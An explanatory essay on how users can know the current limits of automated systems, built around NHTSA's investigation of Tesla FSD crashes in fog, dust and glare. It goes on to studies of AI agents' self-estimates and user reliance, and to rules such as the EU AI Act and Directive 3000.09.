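Tesla's cars used to combine cameras with radar. The company began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who justified the change at the time by writing that the cameras had become so good that radar only added noise, and that people also drive with eyes and a brain. This argument is weakest in fog, where people see badly too and radar still works fairly well.

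When Tesla dropped radar, it added degradation detection software, a form of self-assessment that should recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. The company sent the software to new and existing cars as an update.

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies the car as a 2021 Model Y. Carmakers must report certain crashes involving driver assistance to NHTSA, and Tesla reported this one seven months later, on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection software.

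### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes, one of them fatal, and estimates that 2.4 million cars had the system. It describes the problem as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. It now covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents. Electrek (2026) explains that an engineering analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall.

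By then, NHTSA had also changed its description of the problem to a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Under this description, a car that cannot see through dust may still be acceptable if it detects the dust early enough for the driver to take over.

NHTSA wrote that, in the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar environments, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

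### What the crash reports establish

NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a safety defect. It refers to an "alleged defect" and writes that the available data "raise concerns" about the software. Its account of late and missing warnings is firmer because the agency reviewed individual crashes, but that account covers only those crashes.

Nine crashes cannot show how often the warnings fail, because there is no crash to report when the software recognises a dust cloud and the driver takes over safely. Software that misses one degraded drive in a hundred could produce the same nine crashes as software that misses most of them. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting.

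Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. The update might not have prevented those three, since a driver who gets an earlier warning may still react too late. Tesla's analysis also suggests that the update would have made no difference in the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, but its concerns covered the software before and after the update.

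### What NHTSA asked Tesla

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had impaired FSD, or unaware that they were responsible for intervening. A timely alert could help a driver who had not realised that the cameras were impaired, but a driver who believed that the car was responsible would also have to learn that intervening was the driver's job.

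The letter excludes conditions that a car can clear itself, such as ordinary rain with the wipers on. It includes crashes in which FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before the crash began, so a crash still counts if FSD switches off just before impact. A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) covers 450 m in that time.

#### Distances in each condition

NHTSA asked Tesla for the maximum distance at which FSD detects objects, and the maximum distance at which it classifies them, in clear and well-lit conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Where a condition varies in severity, Tesla has to state the severity for each figure, for example as visibility in metres.

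The detection and classification distances may lead to different safe speeds. Suppose that in glare the car from the earlier stopping example detects an object at 120 m but can't classify it until 70 m. At 30 m/s, the car needs 90 m to stop. It stops in time if it brakes for unidentified objects, but hits the object if it waits to classify it first.

NHTSA also asked how accurately FSD measures the speed of other objects relative to the car. Radar measures this directly, whereas a single camera has to infer it from changes in the image, such as how fast an object appears to grow. Fog blurs the object's edges, which makes this estimate less reliable too.

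If Tesla has no such measurements, it has to explain how and why it expects performance to differ from clear conditions. It would also be unable to tell drivers what speed is safe in fog, because it wouldn't know its system's detection distance there.

#### From obscured view to takeover

Another request in the letter is for Tesla to sort conditions into three groups: those FSD detects and keeps driving in, those it detects and responds to by handing control back, and those it cannot detect. Tesla can list a condition in the third group only if the company has discovered it some other way, such as by reviewing video after a crash.

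For the conditions that FSD does recognise, NHTSA wants to know how long the system takes to recognise the condition once the obscured area comes into view, then to alert the driver and to disengage. In a hypothetical case, a dust cloud comes into view 200 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s. The software takes 2 seconds to recognise the cloud and 1 second to alert the driver, who takes the average 2.7 seconds to respond. By then the car has covered about 171 m, so the driver takes over about 29 m before the cloud. If recognition takes 4 seconds, the driver takes over about 31 m inside it.

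Glare can leave even less time. A car that comes out of a tunnel or over the top of a hill may suddenly face low sun, so the software would have to predict the glare from the time of day and the direction of the road.

#### A yellow alert without a chime

In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked Tesla to explain the change and provide any tests of how it affected safety and drivers' ability to respond.

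The change probably made the alert easier to miss. Drivers tend to respond more slowly to visual requests than to ones with sound, and a driver looking out of the side window might not see a yellow message.

There could also be a good reason for it, such as keeping drivers from learning to ignore the red alerts if most were false or concerned slight degradation. NHTSA asked what confidence threshold triggers each alert, whether drivers can swipe the alert away, and how often the detection software is right and wrong. It also asked whether changes to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking had caused the software to miss more real problems.

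For each crash, Tesla has to list the visibility alerts during that drive, the time between the last alert and the crash, and the speed at impact. The list includes alerts that the car does not show the driver. If a car recorded degraded visibility but displayed nothing, the detection worked and the interface failed.

#### What owners expect

One request is for Tesla's assessment of how well owners' expectations of FSD in reduced visibility match what it can do. Another is for everything Tesla tells owners about FSD's limits in those conditions, before and after they buy the car and while they are using the system.

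NHTSA also listed fifteen public statements. For each one, Tesla has to say whether it matches what the system was designed to do and what it has done in tests or on the road, whether it implies more ability than the system has, and whether Tesla plans to correct it. Several concern the weather:

- Tesla wrote "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" in reply to a video of the system in use in poor visibility.
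- Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post claiming that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.
- Tesla wrote that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions".

NHTSA has asked about these statements but has not ruled on them. They might be true in a narrow sense, since a car can "drive" or "operate" in a whiteout without being able to detect a stationary lorry in time to stop. A video can't settle whether the car has that ability, because if it hit something on one whiteout drive in a hundred, the other 99 would still produce reassuring videos.

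Other statements on the list concern the driver's role. When asked whether drivers could text while using a new version of FSD, Musk replied that they could, depending on the surrounding traffic. In an earlier email to Tesla, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, pointed out that the owner's manuals require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and pay attention at all times. She asked whether the company still held to those instructions and how they fitted with its public statements.

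### Tesla's position

Tesla's main defence is that the driver is responsible. According to a news report about another FSD investigation, reposted by the Canadian information-rights group FIPA, the company has argued to regulators and courts that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. That instruction is correct for a level 2 system, but drivers can't tell from it when to intervene.

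According to NHTSA, Tesla also said on an April 2025 earnings call that a breakthrough it called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation glare causes. The term suggests that the software uses the camera sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. Processing can merge slightly different bright tones into plain white, so raw readings may well preserve objects that glare would otherwise hide, but they cannot recover detail where the sensor itself has reached its maximum.

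Photon counting should help less in fog and dust. Raw readings may preserve faint contrasts, but they can't restore light from an object that droplets or dust have scattered away. In the July letter, NHTSA asked which cars have photon counting, whether it would have helped in each crash, and whether Tesla changed the thresholds of its degradation detection when it introduced photon counting. If Tesla made warnings rarer because it expected the cameras to see well enough, drivers would be worse off in conditions where the cameras couldn't.

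In the letter, NHTSA also asks about a document that Tesla had already given it, titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document relevant to the limits of a camera-only system, but does not describe its contents. The title alone doesn't establish what Tesla's engineers had concluded about radar.

### Tesla's reply

Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on the individual crashes, photon counting, driver alerts and "Radar Saves Us". The answers on detection distances, timing, public statements and owners' understanding were still due in August.

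As of 4 December 2026, there was apparently no public version of the reply and no recall over visibility. Tesla may have replied confidentially. An earlier reply in the same investigation has no public version because Tesla requested confidential treatment for all of it (NHTSA, *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025*, 2025). Tesla also requested confidential treatment for marked parts of its data on 22 incidents (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025) and on eight more (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026).

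A federal judge has accepted part of this secrecy. In a case the *Washington Post* brought to obtain Tesla safety records, the judge ruled that the company's crash narratives and its hardware and software versions are confidential. But *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge could not conclude that releasing operational design domain data would cause harm. NHTSA might therefore get the figures drivers need but be unable to publish all of them.

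### A generated picture of the road

On 21 November 2026, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to some early users, with a wider release planned for December. The release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), describe a new display called Reality View. It generates a realistic moving picture of the car and its surroundings, as if filmed from above, and shows where FSD plans to go. This picture replaces what Tesla calls "explicit model signals".

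A conventional driving display draws a symbol for each object the software has detected. If a driver can see a lorry ahead but the display has no symbol for it, the software has probably missed the lorry. This gives the driver a crude check on what the system has detected.

A generated picture may provide weaker evidence. TechRadar's *Tesla drivers hail new 'Reality Mode' update* reports that, according to Musk, Tesla combines a small world model, which represents how a scene develops, with a diffusion model, which builds an image out of random noise. Models of this type can fill gaps with whatever usually belongs there. If dust hides a stationary van, the model might draw a clear lane instead. Testing would be needed to show whether Reality View does this in dust or fog.

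It is also unclear how closely the picture matches what the car acts on. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) states that the picture comes from the same model that steers the car but does not perfectly match every sensor detection. The screen could therefore omit a pedestrian who affects the steering, or show one who does not.

TechRadar suggests that the display is mainly meant to give people confidence that the car sees the world correctly. For that confidence to match how well the car actually sees, the display would also have to lower it when the car sees badly. The release notes list no such feature, but software that generates the picture could provide one. It could generate the same scene ten times from different random noise. If three pictures contained a van and seven showed an empty lane, the display could blur that part of the road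 instead of showing a single sharp picture.

This would take about ten times as much computing, and it would fail if all ten pictures contained the same mistake. A simpler method would be to grey out the parts of the scene where the cameras supply too little information. The driver would see the grey area move closer as the fog thickened, as long as the software recognised the fog.

The picture also lags behind the road by about a second, or 30 m at 30 m/s. Musk expects to cut the delay by 35%, which would still leave about 20 m. The delay matters little for showing a planned turn, but a driver should not use the picture to check whether a vehicle ahead is braking. DaSilva (2026) raises a more basic objection, that the display competes with the road for the driver's attention, in the title of the article *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View' Instead Of Paying Attention*.

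Version 15 also changes driver monitoring. It now works more often when the driver wears sunglasses, which is useful in low sun, but it is less strict in the faster driving profiles, where the car needs the most distance to stop.

Tesla claims that the new version makes critical interventions 25 times rarer. Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company does not state the baseline. The release notes also do not break the figure down by condition. If 20 of every 1,000 critical interventions used to happen in fog, the total could fall to 40 with no improvement in fog.

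## Software agents, whose limits depend on the task

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to generate text. A software agent combines a language model with tools that can, for instance, search files, edit code or run tests, and it takes many steps without further instructions. The abilities of both depend on the kind of task, its length, the available tools and the information the user supplies.

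One important similarity between software agents and sensor-based systems is that their behavior may not change when they reach their limits. A car in fog keeps its set speed even when it can no longer detect an obstacle in time. A model writes just as fluently when it is wrong, so an agent that has misunderstood a software bug still delivers a tidy patch.

The comparison fails in other respects. A driver can see fog and suspect that the camera is working poorly, whereas nothing about a tax question shows that a model will get it wrong. Fog also affects sensors fairly consistently, so a lidar that misses a van in thin fog will probably miss it in thick fog too, but a model may answer a hard question and fail an easier one. However, software users can often check a result before relying on it, which a driver at 108 km/h cannot do.

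### Error boundaries

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines a model's error boundary as the division between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Formally, the boundary is a function that takes an input and the model's answer and returns "true" or "false". Users form their own version of this function from the features they can see.

Some boundaries are easier to learn than others. A system that is wrong only for older patients with high blood pressure has a simpler boundary than one that is also wrong for younger patients with low blood pressure. A boundary may also be stochastic, meaning that the visible features don't cleanly separate right answers from wrong ones. This can happen because the user can't see the feature that matters. For example, a language model's accuracy may depend on how well its training data covered a subject, and its errors will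 then look random to the user.

Bansal and colleagues tested this in a game. Online workers inspected objects on a virtual production line with advice from an AI system named Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also press a button to get the right answer, but then they earned nothing. Accepting advice therefore made money on average only if it was more than 80% likely to be right. Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers left out the lowest-scoring quarter.

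Teams did better when one combination of features described Marvin's errors than when two did, and worse when the objects had more features. When Marvin made errors only on objects that fit the description, more workers decided correctly as the game went on. When it also failed on 15% of the other objects, the share who did stayed close to half.

These results suggest that a simple boundary can be worth some accuracy. Suppose, as an illustration, that model A reads 90% of a company's invoices correctly and fails only on the handwritten ones, which make up the other 10%. Model B reads 92% correctly, but its errors follow no visible pattern. With the payments from the game, 100 invoices would earn:

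- **Model A, with a user who handles the handwritten invoices:** 90 × 4 = 360 cents
- **Model B, with a user who accepts everything:** 92 × 4 − 8 × 16 = 240 cents

Model B would need to be 98% accurate to match model A. But model A's simple boundary helps only users who have learned it. A user who had not noticed the problem with handwriting would accept everything from model A as well and earn only 200 cents. Bansal and colleagues recommend considering this trade-off when choosing a model, but their experiments did not test it directly.

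As with cars, an update can undo what the user has learned, even if it raises overall accuracy. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) therefore argues that updates should stay compatible with users' expectations. Suppose a new version of model A reads seven of the ten handwritten invoices correctly but misreads two printed ones. Its accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but a user who keeps the old division of work now earns 88 × 4 − 2 × 16 = 320 cents, 40 less than before.

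### How people generalise from one answer to the next

Nobody can try a model on every question, so users generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people do this. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

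For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore selected more pairs that seemed likely to change people's estimates, and trained a small language model to predict these changes. The model predicted a change in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a correct one. A wrong answer to an easy question looks like a bad sign, while a correct one reveals little about harder questions.

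This reasoning works less well for models than for people, whose abilities tend to build on one another. In one of the study's examples, Llama-2 70B calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. In another, it kept track of football players who swapped positions but failed on an almost identical puzzle.

Such gaps can make a stronger model less useful than a weaker one. Vafa and colleagues describe one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user might reasonably conclude that the second model can do all three. If the user then gives it equal numbers of all three types of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong, while the first model, used only for arithmetic, makes no mistakes. The second model still produces more correct answers in total, so the user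 is worse off only if the harm from its mistakes outweighs the benefit of the extra correct answers.

The study's comparison of eight models weakly supports the same conclusion. Its score measures how well people's expectations match a model's answers, and gives wrong answers more weight the surer a user needs to be before relying on the model. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) for users who need to be 50% sure, but lowest (0.379) for those who need to be 99% sure. However, the best model at 99% scored only 0.392, and the expectations came from the trained predictor rather than directly from people. All eight models are also now several generations old.

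Some newer work suggests that people form one overall impression of a model. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found in controlled simulations that beliefs about an AI system carried over from one task to another. It warns that someone impressed by a chatbot's prose may expect it to plan equally well, because the prose and the plans come through the same interface. Descriptions also influence people's impressions, as the names of driving systems do. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) controlled which model people used, varied how it was presented, and concluded that their evaluations reflected expectations more than performance.

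### What models know and what users think they know

The probabilities a language model assigns to its possible answers contain some information about whether the chosen answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of this information reaches users. The 301 participants each read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each was correct. They saw the model's explanation but not its internal probability.

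The researchers used the AUC to measure how well each set of estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, while participants' estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60. Participants also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This overestimate may be smaller in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure.

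Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wording also strongly affected their confidence, which fell when the model said "I am not sure" and rose when it said "I am sure." The researchers then simulated a model whose wording always matched its internal probability by keeping only the ratings for which the two agreed. Participants' estimates were more accurate in this subset.

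When participants overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the user has a better way to find the answer, such as looking it up or asking an expert.

A model's internal probabilities are also an imperfect guide to whether its answers are correct. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that published AUC values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. By its calculation, a model in that range that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold over half of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. Out of 100 questions, it would give fewer than 38 of its 75 correct answers, along with about two wrong ones. Many users would probably prefer a model that answers everything and is wrong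 more often.

### Teaching people when to rely on a model

Some researchers have tried to teach users directly where a system makes errors. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), participants worked through nine examples chosen to show where the AI was better or worse than they were. After each example, they saw the true answer, the AI's prediction and two similar cases, then wrote a rule for themselves to use in future. Only half of the participants described the pattern accurately, and they did significantly better than the rest.

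Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore used software to find the patterns and describe them in words. In one test, participants had to decide whether blurred photographs of roads showed a traffic light. The other test used multiple-choice questions, with answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5.

| Who decides | Traffic lights: correct | Multiple choice: correct |
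|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no training | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after training | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and on-screen advice on when to rely on it | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Training helped participants with the traffic lights, adding about one correct answer in 20, but made no difference on the multiple-choice questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because the AI was far better than the participants, so they had little to add, and because its explanations sometimes already expressed uncertainty. People can also see blur, so a rule about poor visibility is easier to apply than one about which questions a language model tends to get wrong.

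Everyone in the traffic-light test, trained or not, first saw a card showing that the AI's accuracy was 90% in images with more than five traffic lights and 62% in images with one to four. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) similarly proposes telling users how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. Untrained participants, who had only the card, did not outperform the AI, so users may need practice in applying such figures.

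### Whether agents can predict their own success

If users can't see the error boundary, an agent might warn them when a task lies beyond it, as some robots do. In Barkan, Black and Sourbut's *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their probability of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. All of them overestimated it, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could do.

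Models in the study also received a series of nine job offers, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. Each job had a 50% chance of being within the model's ability. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and came to accept only about half of the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. Both models acted consistently with their own estimates of whether they would succeed, so the main problem was that the estimates were inaccurate.

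In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied 100 longer programming tasks. For each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | AUC before the work | AUC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
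| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished patch did not improve the estimates and may have made them worse, though the differences in AUC are not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the agent from how hard the task is. Telling agents to look for bugs helped somewhat. In one case, an agent asked to review an incorrect patch gave it an 85% chance of being correct. An agent told to find problems noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new data, and gave the same patch a 25% chance.

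The two studies differ on how estimates of success change during a task. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, while Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 fell in 97% of tasks. This may be because the first study asked the agent doing the work and the second asked a separate agent. Neither change was much use as a warning of failure. In the second study, estimates fell by similar amounts whether the work succeeded or failed.

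A user could correct for consistent overconfidence by lowering every estimate. Kaddour and colleagues used a statistical version of this correction for GPT-5.2-Codex and reduced the average gap between estimated and actual success to about 1 percentage point. But with an AUC of 0.58, most of the corrected estimates would be close to 35%. They would be well calibrated on average but would give the user little help in deciding which patch to check.

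Newer models also overestimate their own performance. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, models read the record of their own work and forecast their score on hidden test cases. Every model's forecasts were too high on average, from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 points for Gemini 4 Argon. *Blind Spots* (2026) found gaps of 13 to 41 points between estimated and actual success rates on command-line tasks. The models lowered their estimates on the harder of its two benchmarks, but by less than their success rates fell. *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of long research tasks, concludes that early signs of uncertainty cannot predict failure.

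Agents can also be too pessimistic. In *AgentTime* (2026), three models mostly overestimated how long they would need for 222 tasks. Each model's median forecast was 15 minutes, but its median actual time was between 6 and 13 minutes. An agent's forecast of its running time is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust its forecast of success.

### One score, several conditions

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task an agent can complete, defined as the time the task would take a human expert. Its 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the agent succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that these horizons do not measure how long the agent can work unattended.

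The two horizons can be far apart. In late 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. If success follows the type of curve METR fits to its results, the model would succeed on about 72% of one-hour tasks, and would reach 95% only on tasks of about two minutes. The length of task the agent can handle therefore depends on the failure rate a user can tolerate.

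Horizons have since become much longer. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and considers its measurements unreliable beyond that length. A longer horizon is still based on average success across many tasks of similar length. For example, an agent that succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks may always solve four kinds of task and never solve a fifth.

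*EmbodiedLab* (2026), which tests whether agents can find something out by carrying out experiments, shows how much their success can depend on the kind of task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 35.7% of the tasks overall, but on only 10% of those in which it also had to decide what to try, how often, and when to stop. These percentages are rough because there were only 35 tasks in total.

Results also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages the information it receives. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores on the same day for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models, and 99.9% with a harness that included features OpenAI had designed for managing information.

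The harness does not always make such a difference. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of seven models in three coding harnesses. On a set of hard tasks, switching the harness changed the result from pass to fail, or the reverse, in a median of 13% of cases. Rerunning the same agent unchanged changed the result just as often. A user who sees an agent succeed once therefore can't assume that it will succeed at the same task again.

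### What a published evaluation tells the user

A developer's published scores can help a user choose between models, at least if the tests used the same harness and settings. They are much less useful for predicting whether a model will manage the user's task. A general-purpose model has no fixed set of tasks, whereas a car's operational design domain lists the conditions its maker designed it for. Most benchmarks also score results automatically, and a user's requirements may be stricter than those checks. In a test with 60 artificial financial records, Liu and colleagues found five that passed a check of the numbers but failed the reporting requirements. A correct figure in the wrong period would be such an error.

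Scores broken down by kind and length of task would be more useful, particularly if developers used categories that a user can recognise. An accountant who reads that an agent "fails on 30% of tables that continue across a page" knows which tables to check, but could not work that out from a score of "70% on document understanding".

Users can also test a model on their own work, with the same tools and information they intend to use later. This takes many cases, because an agent that handles 20 typical invoices without a mistake could still have a true success rate as low as 86%. An agent with that rate would get all 20 right about 5% of the time. If none of the 20 was handwritten, the test also doesn't show how well the agent handles handwriting.

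## The case for keeping users aware, premise by premise

Rules for cars, software and weapons increasingly assume that users should know how well a system can currently do its task. The argument behind this assumption has five premises:

1. The system's abilities change with conditions in ways that matter.
2. A person is responsible for deploying or supervising the system.
3. That person can do so well only by knowing its present abilities.
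4. Interfaces and training can supply this knowledge.
5. A person who has the knowledge can act on it in time.

If all five premises are true, there is a good case that makers should supply the knowledge. But a premise may be true of one system or decision and false of another. An operator planning a drone search has several minutes to consider the weather, while a driver whose car has failed to detect a stopped lorry may have three seconds.

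### Changes that affect what the user should do

The first premise is the easiest to defend, but not every change matters. If mist cuts a car's detection distance from 160 to 120 m and the car needs 90 m to stop, the driver doesn't have to do anything, and a message would distract them for no benefit. The argument therefore supports telling users about changes that should alter their decisions.

Users may still need to follow such changes as systems improve, because uneven improvement can make their expectations less accurate. In the earlier worked example, the car succeeded in 97.4% of all situations but only 75% of those in glare. If its maker eliminated every failure in clear weather and rain, the overall rate would rise to 98.75%. A driver who expected that rate everywhere would then be almost 24 percentage points too confident in glare, up from 22.

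### Who the rules put in charge

The second premise is partly a matter of law, because several sets of rules assume a person is in charge and require makers to give that person information.

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to supply instructions for use that state the accuracy to expect, based on the provider's tests, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Under Article 14, providers must enable the people who oversee a system to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance, and to override or stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

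An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. They do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws, or to systems used only for military purposes.

A provider could apparently satisfy Article 13 by giving one accuracy figure and listing the circumstances that reduce accuracy, without stating how much each reduces it. A nurse might then learn that a triage system is less accurate with confused patients, but not whether it misjudges one in fifty of them or one in five.

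UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers cars that steer and control their speed under the driver's supervision. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, give escalating warnings if not, and notify the driver when it detects that it has reached a design limit. Manufacturers must not describe the system in ways that lead customers to overestimate it. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations.

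The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must also develop training, doctrine and tactics for these systems.

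Status feedback may not include how well the weapon can currently tell targets apart. Patriot crews in 2003 could see how the software had classified an aircraft, but not how often that label was wrong. The directive deals with new conditions mainly through tests and reviews. If the military modifies an approved autonomous weapon for a substantially different environment, senior officials must approve it again before development and before fielding. Certain defences against incoming attacks are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them and they target only objects.

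No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States discussed one in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They did not agree to negotiate one. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, and the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus.

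The person operating an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. Humanitarian law already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take feasible precautions. A commander can hardly do either without some idea of how the weapon will behave in its current surroundings.

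### Systems that restrict their own use

The law may put a person in charge, but a designer can still ask whether the system needs one. A system that works badly in fog could be designed not to run in fog. A driverless taxi that pulls over when visibility drops does not need a passenger who understands its limits. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires a weapon to end an engagement or get further input from the operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the time, area and other limits the commander intended.

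A system can block its own use only in conditions it can detect. A car can easily check its location against a map, but dust and glare are harder to detect. Warnings depend on detection too. A car that can warn its driver that it detects obstacles at 70 m but needs 90 m to stop can also slow down by itself. So when a system can assess its own limits, restricting its use has an advantage over informing the user, because it works even if the user is not paying attention. The user's knowledge helps most when the system cannot detect its limits but a person can, for instance by noticing low sun ahead.

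Refusing to run also has drawbacks. A car that hands back control in fog leaves the driver with the hardest part of the journey, perhaps after months of little practice. Stopping is not always safe, since a car stopped in a motorway lane is an obstacle for others. Somebody still has to decide whether to start a trip the system may not be able to finish.

Another arrangement keeps the person driving and uses automation as a backup, so drivers would stay in practice and have less need to supervise the automation. *Adaptive automation* tested this in a simulator where the automation steered when an eye tracker detected the driver looking away. But each drive lasted only 350 seconds and included no other traffic or emergencies, and the tracker sometimes lost track of the driver's eyes.

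### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

Two crashes in 2024 show what one kind of restriction can and cannot prevent. Both cars were using BlueCruise, Ford's level 2 system, which allows hands-free driving but requires the driver to watch the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in the United States and makes recommendations, but cannot regulate. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both crashes.

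Ford limits hands-free driving to mapped roads. The NTSB considers this beneficial because it doesn't rely on drivers to obey a restriction. But two Fords were on permitted roads when they hit stationary vehicles at night. In San Antonio, one travelling at about 75 mph (120 km/h) hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, in Philadelphia, another hit two stopped cars at about 72 mph in roadworks with a 45 mph limit, killing the drivers of both stopped cars. Neither Ford braked or steered away, and neither did its driver.

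Weather was not a factor in either crash, but the NTSB found that the cars' collision avoidance systems probably couldn't handle the combination of darkness, motorway speed and a stationary vehicle. A map of permitted roads can't exclude this combination because it can occur on any of those roads after sunset.

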